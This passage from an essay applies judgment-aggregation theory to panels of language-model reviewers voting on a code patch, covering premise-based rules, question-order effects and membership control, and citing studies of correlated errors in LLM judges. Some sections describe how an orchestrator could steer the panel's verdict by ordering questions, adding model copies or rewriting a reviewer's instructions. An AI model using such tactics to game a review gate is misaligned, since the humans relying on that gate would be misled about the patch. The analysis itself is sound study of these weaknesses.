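Cariani and colleagues use the Bonn and Berlin example to show this dependence on description. Only the premise-based verdict changes with the choice of basic questions, while a majority vote on whether to move both institutions gives "no" under either description. Similarly, a direct vote on *c* rejects the patch however the orchestrator sorts the faults, which is an advantage of the conclusion-based rule.

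They also consider changing the aggregation rule along with the description, so that the verdict stays the same. They leave open whether anyone can justify a specific scheme of this kind, and expect that one would be very hard to put into practice.

Their requirement of immunity to reframing applies to equivalent descriptions. Describing faults by kind is not equivalent to describing them by location, since knowing what kind of fault a patch has does not tell us where it is. But both analyses fit into a finer description with four questions, one for each kind of fault in each place. If the answers to these four questions are the premises, only one member alleges each fault, and the patch passes again.

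Four independent questions allow sixteen judgment sets, which is enough for the theorem to apply. A rule immune to every redescription would therefore have to settle this three-way split in favour of a member chosen in advance.

Theorists have often required premises to be logically independent of one another or to settle everything else on the agenda. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, drop these restrictions and allow any part of the agenda to serve as the premises, as long as it includes the negation of each of its propositions. They require the committee to decide each premise separately and to adopt any unanimous answer on a premise. For conclusions, they require only that the committee adopt unanimous answers.

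Even this modest combination can fail. Suppose the orchestrator also asks the three models to confirm the acceptance criterion, that a patch is free of faults exactly when it has neither kind of fault, and all three do. If the orchestrator then treats *p*, *q* and *c* as the premises, the majority answers are yes, yes and no, so the committee must conclude that the criterion is false even though every member accepts it. Dietrich and Mongin give the same example for a court and its legal doctrine.

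Making the criterion a premise and deducing *c* seems more sensible. But suppose A changes its mind about the criterion. It still finds no functional or security fault, but it thinks the patch is too slow and counts slowness as a third kind of fault.

| | *p* | *q* | Criterion | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

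All three premises pass, and together they entail *c*. The committee accepts a patch that every member rejects.

A different way of counting votes on the premises would not solve this problem. Dietrich and Mongin prove that, for three or more members and complete, consistent collective answers, their requirements force a dictatorship on the premises exactly when three conditions hold:

- Some minimal inconsistent set of propositions contains at least three premises.
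- Some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when one negates two of the premises in it.
- Chains of conditional entailment, running through premises only, lead from every premise to every other.

The premises *p*, *q* and the criterion meet all three conditions if "exactly when" has its ordinary logical meaning. If the committee may leave some questions open, the theorem allows an oligarchy instead, in which a premise passes only if everyone in a fixed group accepts it. If only *p* and *q* are premises and *c* is the conclusion, only the second condition holds. Majority voting on the premises then never overrides a unanimous view, because the majorities for *p* and *q* must share a member.

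### Which rule finds the truth more often?

None of this shows which verdict on the patch is more likely to be correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their paper *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), compare how likely each of the two rules is to give the correct verdict. Their example is a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if both their teaching and their research are good enough. They assume that every member judges each premise correctly with the same probability, that mistakes are independent across members and premises, and that each premise is equally likely to be true, independently of the other.

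Suppose three models are each right about a premise 80% of the time. The probability that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the patch is sound, the premise-based committee accepts it when the majority on each premise is right, which has probability 0.896², or about 80%. Under the conclusion-based rule, a member votes to accept only if it is right about both premises, which has probability 0.64. At least two of the three do so about 70% of the time.

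The order reverses if the patch has exactly one kind of fault. The premise-based committee wrongly accepts it about 9% of the time, and the conclusion-based committee about 7%. So the premise-based committee catches fewer of these faulty patches but also rejects fewer sound ones.

The overall comparison depends on how common sound patches are. The formulas in Bovens and Rabinowicz give these chances of a correct verdict for a committee of three.

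| Accuracy on each premise | Chance that each premise is true | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 50% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 48.8% | 40.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 95.5% | 96.3% |

Neither rule does well in the third row, where accepting every patch without looking would be right 81% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based rule is better in most cases. The conclusion-based rule tends to do better when the committee is small, its members are not very accurate, and the premises are seldom true. Its advantage comes from members who reach the right verdict through mistakes about the premises. For example, a model that misses a security fault in a patch but reports a functional fault that isn't there still correctly votes to reject the patch.

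If the committee has to be right for the right reasons, the premise-based rule always does at least as well. Whenever most members are right about both premises, a majority is right about each, but a majority can be right about each without most members being right about both. In a large committee whose members are 60% accurate on each premise, the majority on each premise is almost certain to be right, but only about 36% of members are right about both, so it is very unlikely that most members are. The right reasons matter to a developer who has to repair the patch, but they may not matter for an automatic gate that only blocks or admits patches.

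*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* showed that the assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful for language models, so a large panel may behave more like a small one. That would weaken the case for the premise-based rule when the models are mediocre and faults are common.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also raise a problem for conclusions that take more than one step to reach. Suppose a login patch must limit repeated attempts, with either a delay or a lockout, and must record them, in either a local log or a central one. One model detects a delay, another detects a lockout, and the third detects neither. Their results for the two logs split the same way. If the orchestrator takes a majority vote on each of the four features, none passes and the committee rejects the patch. If it takes a majority vote on "limits attempts" and on "records attempts", both pass and the committee accepts the patch.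 So after choosing the premise-based rule and a single analysis, the orchestrator must still choose the level at which to apply the rule.

Members who want the right verdict may also do better by voting insincerely. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) studies members who all want the correct decision but have imperfect evidence and vote strategically. It considers equilibria in which all members use the same strategy and no member could improve the expected result by changing only its own. Every such equilibrium under the conclusion-based rule has a counterpart under the premise-based rule that produces the same decisions.

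In the proof, members choose one combination of premise answers that leads to acceptance and one that leads to rejection, and use them in place of "yes" and "no" on the conclusion. The premise-based rule can therefore do at least as well as voting on the conclusion directly, but in this equilibrium the premise answers need not reflect what any member believes about the premises. The result offers little assurance to an orchestrator that wants the committee's reasons as well as its verdict.

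The premise-based rule can also do strictly better than voting on the conclusion. In one of their examples, three members must accept a proposal if at least two of three premises are true. When only the first and third are true, each member sees both with probability one half and otherwise misses one of them. In every other case, the members see everything correctly. The best common strategy for voting on the conclusion leads to the wrong decision 17.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for honest voting on the premises, where a member who has missed one true premise can still contribute what it knows about the other.

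The advantage almost always disappears in large groups. Under nearly all patterns of evidence, voting on the conclusion has equilibria in which the chance of error approaches zero as independent members join. But these equilibria can require members to randomize their votes with specific probabilities. Honest members in the model of Bovens and Rabinowicz don't adjust their votes this way, so at 60% accuracy a large committee that votes directly on the conclusion would reject nearly every sound patch.

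### Who picks the rule?

Kornhauser and Sager favour letting the judges vote on which method to use. This could work if the judges choose on principle. But if A, B and C have already examined the patch and each supports the method that leads to its own verdict, B and C will outvote A, just as they would in a direct vote on *c*, and the committee will reject the patch.

People seem to let the verdict influence how they choose to count votes. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 participants the yes/no answers of seven evaluators about an employee. One majority found the employee competent and another found the employee motivated, but only two evaluators found both. Participants read an argument for counting the votes on each quality separately and an argument for counting the evaluators who found both. Afterward,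 61% followed the separate votes and called the employee competent and motivated. When the same participants later saw the same pattern of answers with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the positive words, only 45% followed the separate votes.

A second experiment, with 244 other participants, replaced "and" with "or". In the positive version, the direct vote on the combined statement favoured the employee, and 57% of participants followed it. In the negative version, the direct vote went against the employee, and 44% followed it. In both experiments, a majority chose the method kinder to the employee. Participants always saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected their choices.

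A language model acting as orchestrator may have to make a similar choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether models choose an aggregation rule on their own when reasonable rules disagree. The study used ratings rather than linked yes/no answers. Two users each rated five options, and the model had to recommend one option for both. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating. The other, called "least misery", picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the users gave option C ratings of 1 and 9 and option D ratings of 4 and 4, so the first rule picked C and the second picked D.

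Du built 1,000 pairs of users with random ratings and another 1,000 from real film ratings. For 600 pairs in each set, the two rules picked different options. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus received every pair under three conditions, for 18,000 responses in all. In one condition, the user only asked for a recommendation. In another, the user kept the right to choose the rule and told the model to ask before recommending anything if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the third, the user told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences and explain it briefly.

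The table shows how the models behaved when the rules disagreed. The last four rows give the share of recommendations that matched the highest-total rule.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option, nobody given the choice of rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended an option, user kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended an option, model given the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
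| Highest total, random ratings, nobody given the choice | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Highest total, random ratings, model given the choice | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Highest total, film ratings, nobody given the choice | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Highest total, film ratings, model given the choice | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

So the models usually settled the question themselves unless the user had reserved it. When the user had, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked how to proceed. Under the same instruction, they still recommended an option in 82.8% to 100% of cases when it was both users' favourite, so they were not just refusing to answer. The models differed more when the users had different favourites but the two rules gave the same result. GPT then made a recommendation in 1.0% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%.

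Inability to apply the rules doesn't explain the differences between models, because they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use. Each model also doesn't seem to have a fixed rule of its own. In a separate test where nobody was given the choice, repeating an identical prompt changed the selected option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude.

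The study doesn't test a choice between premises and conclusions, and its two users with numerical ratings differ greatly from three reviewers of a patch. Still, I expect that an orchestrating model given the table of answers from A, B and C, but no stated rule, would return a verdict rather than a question about which answers are binding. Its developer would then have left that choice to the model without deciding to do so.

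### Are some premises natural?

One could reply that the orchestrator is rarely this free, because the subject or the law determines the premises. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, make a similar distinction between basic and derivative events. Where this distinction applies, it makes sense to combine the members' probabilities for the basic events first and let the results constrain the probabilities of the derivative events.

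The reply is strongest in court. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, explains that legal doctrine fixes the issues a case raises and determines which decision follows from each combination of answers. A judge in the contract case cannot replace "was there a valid contract?" with a more convenient question. But the court must first characterise the case, which means deciding which part of the law is relevant. Mongin adds that the more a doctrine rests on earlier rulings, the closer judges come to making law. So judges keep some discretion, although they exercise it at an earlier stage and usually have to defend it.

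A written acceptance policy could do the same for patches. Sorting faults by kind is arguably natural, since engineers already test security and function separately. But if one team maintains the changed files and another maintains the files that depend on them, sorting by location is natural too, because each team can then see whether it has work to do. Cariani and colleagues accept that a group can agree on its premises, and they recommend immunity to reframing for groups that cannot. A committee with two good descriptions of the same patch may be such a group.

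Fixing the premises before anyone examines the patch prevents the orchestrator from choosing them to suit a particular set of answers, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. If a policy splits a premise into several narrower ones that must all be true, every patch that passed before still passes, because anyone who accepted the broad premise must accept each narrower one. Some patches that used to fail will now pass, because their critics now object to different premises. A policy writer can therefore make the committee more lenient by dividing the premises finely, without knowing anything about the patches to come.

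## Settling the questions in a different order

Suppose the orchestrator must ask every member about *p* (no functional fault), *q* (no security fault) and *c* (free of faults), and may not call any of them a premise. If the committee settles the questions one at a time and keeps its earlier answers, the orchestrator can still determine the verdict by choosing which question comes last.

List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2004) gives several reasons why a group might let earlier decisions bind later ones. The law may require courts to follow precedent, a government that breaks a commitment may lose credibility, and some decisions are too hard to reverse. A review committee might have a similar reason if it has already told a developer that a patch has no functional fault.

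### Six orders, three results

The sequential rule works as follows.

1. Take the next proposition on the list.
2. If the answers so far imply that it is true, or that it is false, accept what they imply.
3. Otherwise, take a majority vote and accept the result.
4. Repeat until no propositions remain.

The committee never accepts an answer that contradicts its earlier ones, so the result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order of the questions. As before, A finds no fault, B finds only a security fault and C finds only a functional one.

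| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *c* | *p*: yes, 2–1 | *q*: yes, 2–1 | *c*: yes, implied | accepted |
| *q*, *p*, *c* | *q*: yes, 2–1 | *p*: yes, 2–1 | *c*: yes, implied | accepted |
| *p*, *c*, *q* | *p*: yes, 2–1 | *c*: no, 2–1 | *q*: no, implied | rejected |
| *c*, *p*, *q* | *c*: no, 2–1 | *p*: yes, 2–1 | *q*: no, implied | rejected |
| *q*, *c*, *p* | *q*: yes, 2–1 | *c*: no, 2–1 | *p*: no, implied | rejected |
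| *c*, *q*, *p* | *c*: no, 2–1 | *q*: yes, 2–1 | *p*: no, implied | rejected |

The second question always goes to a vote because the first answer leaves it open. The first two answers then determine the third, which goes against the majority each time. The result is A's judgment set if *c* comes last, B's if *q* does, and C's if *p* does.

In *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*, Peleg and Zamir (2018) get the same results for three judges in a contract case. They argue that every problem of this kind has a natural order, which here puts *p* and *q* before *c*. The other orders do lead to some strange reasoning. In the order *c*, *p*, *q*, the committee rejects the patch, finds no functional fault, and concludes there must be a security fault, although two of its three members found none.

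*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a more disturbing example. Most members of a government believe that a country has no weapons of mass destruction. Most also believe that action against it is right if and only if it has such weapons, and most want to take action. If the government votes first on the weapons and then on the principle, it decides not to act. If it votes first on the action and then on the principle, it infers that the country has the weapons.

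Yet the verdict can depend on the order of the questions even when reasons come before conclusions. Take the version of the patch example with two more questions, *r* (no fault in the changed files) and *s* (no fault in the dependent files), where most members accept *s* but reject *r*. The conclusion, *c*, comes last in both of the following orders. If the order is *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *c*, the committee accepts *p* and *q*, the other answers follow from those two, and it accepts the patch. If the order is *r*, *s*, *p*, *q*, *c*, the committee rejects *r*, so the patch has a fault. It then accepts *s* and *p*, infers a security fault, and rejects the patch.

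### When the order matters

List distinguishes strong from weak path dependence. Path dependence is strong if the committee accepts a proposition under one order and its negation under another. It is weak if the results differ in any way between orders, such as when the committee answers a question under one order but leaves it open under another. If the committee answers every question whatever the order, the two kinds coincide.

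The test for both uses the answers the committee would give if it took each question by itself, which under majority voting are the majority answers. Strong path dependence on a proposition occurs if and only if some consistent set of these answers implies the proposition and another implies its negation. In the patch example, majorities accept *p* and *q*, which together imply *c*, but a majority also rejects *c*.

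The proof rests on the fact that if a consistent set of the committee's separate answers implies a proposition, the orchestrator can get the committee to accept it by asking those questions first. Conversely, the committee accepts a proposition only if it wins a vote or follows from propositions that won earlier votes, so every accepted proposition is implied by such a set. When one set implies *c* and another implies its negation, the orchestrator can choose the verdict by choosing which set goes first.

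If the separate answers are all consistent with one another, strong path dependence cannot occur. Weak path dependence can still occur, but only if the answers have a gap, meaning that they imply something the committee would not accept in a separate vote. Suppose a committee of five accepts only what at least four members accept. Three members find no fault, one finds only a functional fault, and one finds only a security fault. Then *p* and *q* have four supporters each, but *c* has three and its negation has two. The committee leaves *c* open if it starts with *c*, but accepts *c* if it starts with *p* and *q*.

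List's second result is that groups cannot avoid path dependence just by finding a better voting method. It assumes that members may hold any complete and consistent judgment set, that all members count equally, that the same voting method applies to every proposition, and that the committee always answers every question. Under these assumptions, no voting method guarantees that the order never matters when the agenda includes two independent propositions and their conjunction, such as *p*, *q* and *c*.

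To see why, suppose that the order never mattered. Then the committee's answer to each question would always be the result of its vote on that question, as it is when the question comes first. So its separate votes would always have to be consistent. But with A, B and C, the propositions *p*, *q* and not-*c* each have two supporters and one opponent, so a method that treats all members and all propositions alike must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is accepting none, because that means accepting *c* while rejecting *p*.

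We can extend the argument to larger odd committees by adding pairs of members in which one accepts *p*, *q* and *c* and the other rejects all three. In an even committee, the members could split equally on *c*, and the method would then have to accept either both *c* and its negation or neither.

Under the theorem, every such method fails for some combinations of answers, but not necessarily all. If C also found a security fault, the majority would accept *p* and reject *q* and *c*, as B does, and every order would lead to that result. List shows that the order doesn't matter under majority voting if an odd number of members can line up so that, on each question, those who say yes stand all to the left or all to the right of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the median member on every question. The original A, B and C cannot line up this way, because each is alone on one question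 and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

### What the orchestrator can reach

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) prove in *The Condorcet set* that, when there are no tied votes, the results sequential majority voting can reach under different orders are exactly those in the Condorcet set. A consistent judgment set belongs to the Condorcet set if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more.

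For the patch, A's set agrees with the majority on *p* and *q*, B's on *p* and *c*, and C's on *q* and *c*. The remaining set, in which the patch has both kinds of fault, agrees with the majority only on *c*. No order leads to it, because B's and C's sets each agree with the majority on *c* and one more proposition. The three reachable sets are the ones that tied under the Kemeny rule. This overlap is expected because a judgment set that wins under the Kemeny rule always belongs to the Condorcet set.

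Whenever the majority answers contradict each other, the orchestrator can choose from at least three results. Since any two majorities share a member, a contradiction involves at least three majority answers. The orchestrator can take a smallest contradictory group and put any one of its answers last. The committee then reverses that answer and keeps the rest of the group.

Nehring and colleagues also show that the answers that can change with the order are exactly those in a minimal inconsistent set of majority answers. If the orchestrator also asks whether the patch has enough documentation, no order can change that answer, because the question has no logical connection to the others.

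In the version with five questions, the order cannot change the answer on *s*, but it can change the other four. The possible results are no faults, only a security fault in the changed files, or only a functional fault in the changed files. To get the patch accepted, the orchestrator must have the committee settle both *p* and *q* before *r* and *c*. An order drawn at random would do this one time in six, compared with one time in three when the committee considers only *p*, *q* and *c*.

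With so few questions, an agenda setter can find a suitable order by inspection. Whether finding one remains practical for long agendas depends on how much computation the search requires.

### Overruling a unanimous committee

Sequential voting can even reverse an answer that all members agree on. In List's example, three ministers decide whether to increase spending on education, health and defence. They all oppose higher taxes but accept that increasing all three budgets would require them.

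| | Education | Health | Defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the ministers vote on taxes first, they reject the increase. Education and health spending then pass, and the ministers must turn down defence despite a majority for it. If they vote on the three spending items first, all three pass, and the government must raise taxes even though every minister opposes it.

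The same can happen when three reviewers each report a fault in a different component (login, payment or logging) and the committee votes on the components before voting on the whole patch.

In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) prove that an agenda allows such reversals if and only if it has a minimal inconsistent set of at least four propositions. On the agenda *p*, *q* and *c*, the largest such set has three: *p*, *q* and not-*c*. Two majority decisions can force the committee's answer on the remaining question, but the two majorities share a member, who agrees with the forced answer. With three components and an overall verdict, the largest such set has four propositions, and three majorities need not have a member in common.

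Starting with the overall verdict would protect the unanimous rejection, but the committee could then overrule a unanimous answer to another question. Suppose one reviewer finds no fault, another finds one in the login code, and the third finds one in the payment code. All three consider the logging code sound. If the committee rejects the patch, then clears login and payment, it must conclude that the fault is in the logging code. In the same way, any fixed order of these four questions can lead the committee to overrule a unanimous answer to the last one. Nehring and colleagues show that a suitable order prevents this when the committee ranks options or sorts them into classes, but that no such order exists for many other agendas.

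### Raising the threshold

A committee could also demand more than a simple majority. Dietrich and List study quota rules, under which a committee accepts a proposition if enough members support it to reach a fixed threshold. Suppose the same threshold *m* applies to every proposition, the committee has *n* members, and the largest minimal inconsistent set has *z* propositions. Then different orders never lead to contradictory answers if and only if *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*.

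*z* is 3 for the agenda *p*, *q* and *c*, so the threshold must be above two-thirds. A committee of three then needs the votes of all three members, a committee of five needs four, and a committee of nine needs seven. With three components and an overall verdict, *z* is 4 and the threshold must be above three-quarters.

Such thresholds do not remove weak path dependence, as the committee of five showed. Removing it requires unanimity, unless *z* is 2, in which case any threshold above one-half is enough. An agenda's *z* is 2 if all its logical connections are simple implications between two propositions, as with the threshold questions about a fault's severity. On the patch agenda, A, B and C would need unanimity, and would then accept none of *p*, *q* and *c* and none of their negations.

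The thresholds can also differ between propositions, which makes it possible to answer every question without any path dependence. The cost is high, however. Write *m*(*p*) for the number of supporters that *p* needs. To get exactly one answer to each question, the thresholds for a proposition and its negation must add up to *n* + 1. Dietrich and List's conditions for path independence then reduce to these for the patch:

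- *m*(*c*) must be at least as large as *m*(*p*) and *m*(*q*), so that the committee never accepts *c* while rejecting *p* or *q*.
- *m*(*p*) + *m*(*q*) must be at least *n* + *m*(*c*), so that *p* and *q* never both pass while *c* fails.

Since *m*(*c*) is at least *m*(*p*), the second condition requires *m*(*q*) to be at least *n*. By the same reasoning, *m*(*p*) must be at least *n*, which means *m*(*c*) must be too. The propositions *p*, *q* and *c* therefore each need unanimous support. This is the independent rule discussed earlier, which reports both kinds of fault when no reviewer has found more than one. List's impossibility result does not apply to this rule because the rule treats propositions differently from their negations.

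### Members who vote with the order in mind

A fixed order stops the orchestrator from choosing a convenient one, but members can still exploit it. Suppose the ministers always vote on taxes, education, health and defence in that order. Minister 3 supports more spending on both health and defence but cares most about defence. If Minister 3 votes against the health increase, that increase fails, and the government can then increase defence spending without raising taxes. Peleg and Zamir's contract case is similar, and works like B's false report under the premise-based rule.

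List's third result is that no member can gain by misreporting if the order makes no difference for a given set of answers. It assumes that extra support never hurts a proposition's chances, and that if one result matches a member's own judgments wherever another does, the member likes it at least as much. Even when there is path dependence, members may have no opportunity to manipulate the result, because there may be nobody whose single vote would change a relevant answer.

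Dietrich and List find a tighter connection by considering all possible answers together. A sequential quota rule that answers every question is strategy-proof if and only if it is path-independent, given a technical condition on how one states the thresholds.

*Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence* (Lehtinen, 2014) argues that path dependence does not require a voting cycle when voters vote strategically without knowing how the others will vote. In a voting cycle, one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X. This is how inconsistent majority judgments appear in rankings. The argument therefore implies that the order can matter even when the majority's judgments are consistent, which the results above might seem to rule out.

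In one of Lehtinen's examples, three voters choose among options X, Y and Z. Two value Y at 1, X at 0.9 and Z at 0. The third values X at 1, Z at 0.9 and Y at 0. A majority prefers Y to each of the other options, so there is no cycle. The first vote is between X and Y, and the winner then faces Z. All three voters think X would beat Z with probability 0.9 and Y would beat Z with probability 0.7.

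For the first two voters, sending X to the final has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while sending Y has an expected value of 0.7. So they vote for X although they prefer Y, and X wins the final. If Y had entered only in the final, where nobody has a reason to vote strategically, Y would have won.

The example is consistent with List's theorem, which assumes that the members' answers stay fixed while the order changes. Here, the two voters vote differently between X and Y depending on when that vote takes place. They would have had no reason to abandon Y if they had known how the others would vote. Still, the example shows that an auditor cannot rule out path dependence just by checking that the members' sincere judgments produce consistent majorities. In Lehtinen's simulations with 201 voters, strategic voting increased path dependence on average but reduced it when no option could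 beat all the others.

### One agent, two presentations

The order of questions can also affect a single agent. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the sequential model to explain framing effects, in which different presentations of the same problem lead people to choose differently.

One of their examples is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

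Gold and List suppose that an agent considers some background propositions before deciding which programme is better. The agent is inclined to accept both that one shouldn't risk saving nobody, which favours the certain option, and that one shouldn't consign some people to certain death, which favours the gamble. When the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, the agent thinks of the first principle, accepts it and concludes that the certain option is better. When they are described in terms of deaths, the agent thinks of the second principle instead and concludes that the gamble is better.

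On this account, a framing effect requires two orders that lead the agent to opposite decisions, and two presentations that induce those orders. By List's theorem, such orders exist exactly when some of the agent's inclinations imply one decision and others imply the opposite. This can happen even if the agent is never inclined to accept both a proposition and its negation.

The second condition is empirical, and the evidence for it is indirect. Gold and List discuss experiments in which people prefer to play a gamble with a likely small prize but set a higher selling price on one with an unlikely large prize. In one study, people who showed this reversal spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. This fits the idea that the task changes which considerations come first, but it doesn't show the order in which people accept propositions.

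The account makes several assumptions about the agent:

- The agent has a yes-or-no inclination on each proposition considered by itself, and these inclinations are the same under both presentations.
- The agent holds on to what it has already accepted. It could instead revise an earlier answer when a new one conflicts with it.
- The agent does not find and resolve the conflict beforehand. Doing so can be demanding, because it means working out what whole sets of propositions imply.

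In the examples, the agent also stops once it reaches a decision, so it may never consider the principle that points the other way.

A language model that reviews a patch in one long conversation could fit this description. If it is inclined to answer yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to *c*, and it sticks to its earlier answers, the order of the questions determines its verdict before the committee votes. Its final answers would be consistent, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem. Asking each question in a separate conversation would expose the contradiction, because the model would have no earlier answers to stick to. Experiments have found order effects in language-model judges, but these could also have other causes, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

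## Changing who judges and how the issues are grouped

Two extra copies of model C, which vote as C does, are enough to block the patch, even if nobody can alter the questions, the premises or the order. Without them, A, B and C accept the patch under the premise-based rule because *p* (no functional fault) and *q* (no security fault) each pass by two votes to one.

| | *p* | *q* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
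| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| First copy of C | no | yes | no |
| Second copy of C | no | yes | no |
| Result | no, 3–2 | yes, 4–1 | no, implied |

The committee now reports a functional fault and no security fault, which is C's view, although A, B and C have not changed their answers and the copies have found nothing new. Three identical members out of five are a majority on every question, so copying B twice would produce B's verdict, and copying A twice would get the patch accepted even in a direct vote on *c*.

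### Adding, deleting and replacing members

In *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues define three ways a chair can control a committee's membership. The chair knows how all current and potential members would answer, and wants to bring the collective answers closer to a desired set, which can be a single answer such as "reject the patch". The chair can add members from a pool of candidates or delete current members, in each case up to a fixed number, or replace some members with the same number of candidates.

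Bribery changes members' votes without changing the membership. The briber can alter the judgment sets of up to a fixed number of members or, in a variant called microbribery, up to a fixed number of individual answers on premises. Changing one such answer is enough to block the patch, just as B blocked it by falsely reporting a functional fault.

The distinction between replacing a member and bribing one can blur for language models. Suppose an orchestrator adds "be strict about functional faults" to B's instructions, and B then reports such a fault. The orchestrator has replaced B if a member is a model together with its instructions, but this looks more like bribery if a member is just the model.

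Removing a member from a small committee can have odd effects. If a premise needs more than half the votes, removing any one of the three models blocks the patch. Even removing B, which would itself reject the patch, blocks it, because A and C then split evenly on *p*. If ties count in favour of a premise, the patch passes whichever model is removed, even when the remaining two are B and C, which would both reject it. Replacing A with a copy of C blocks the patch and keeps the committee at three members.

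A committee could require a fixed number of yes votes instead of a share of the members. If *p* needs two yes votes however many members there are, adding copies of C cannot block it. But adding members can then only help a premise pass, which suits a chair who wants approval.

Controlling the membership is often legitimate. Baumeister and colleagues point out that parties to an arbitration may appoint several arbitrators because the case is complicated, or because they hope to get a sympathetic one. American trial lawyers may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, which lets them remove jurors whose bias they suspect but can't prove. It has also let them exclude jurors by race. *DLawBench* deletes a member for a good reason when it drops a judge from the same vendor as the model under test.

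### Copies and near-copies

In an example from the survey by Baumeister and colleagues, a chief judge wants to save a colleague accused of taking a bribe. Three judges are about to convict under the premise-based rule, so she appoints two more from three candidates, two of whom hold views that suit her aim.

An orchestrator doesn't need such luck, because it can call C again. A second person who shares C's views is hard to find, has to agree to serve, and might change their mind after reading the patch. Another copy of a model runs on the same weights and takes one more call. The orchestrator can also make the copy look like a different member by giving it a new prompt or using a slightly retrained version.

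Researchers usually measure how much such members add by checking how often they are wrong about the same items. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this formula to ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, that had to pick the better of two responses. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

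Retraining the same model with a different seed adds little to a panel. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second was worth only 0.11 of a judge to the panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries that used only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose only slightly with more votes, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

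Choosing models from different companies isn't a reliable solution either. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| The same five, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
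| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok rarely erred, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The table also shows that a panel with more independent information isn't necessarily more accurate, since weak judges can be wrong in different ways. Part of the drop in accuracy from five judges to ten comes from ties, which Hossain and colleagues count as wrong.

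*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a similar result. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Family does matter in some tests, however. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) used a second model to audit the verdicts of a Qwen judge that misleading cues could sway. An auditor from another family helped more than a second Qwen model on three of the four biases tested.

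Enlarging a panel soon stops helping because the judges share errors. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so at the correlation of 0.39 found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, no number of judges is worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Five judges supplied 90% of what nine did. On the main dataset, removing a single judge made the panel more accurate in six of the nine possible cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 percentage points. The same paper estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which suggests that human judges are less likely than AI judges to be accidental near-duplicates of one another.

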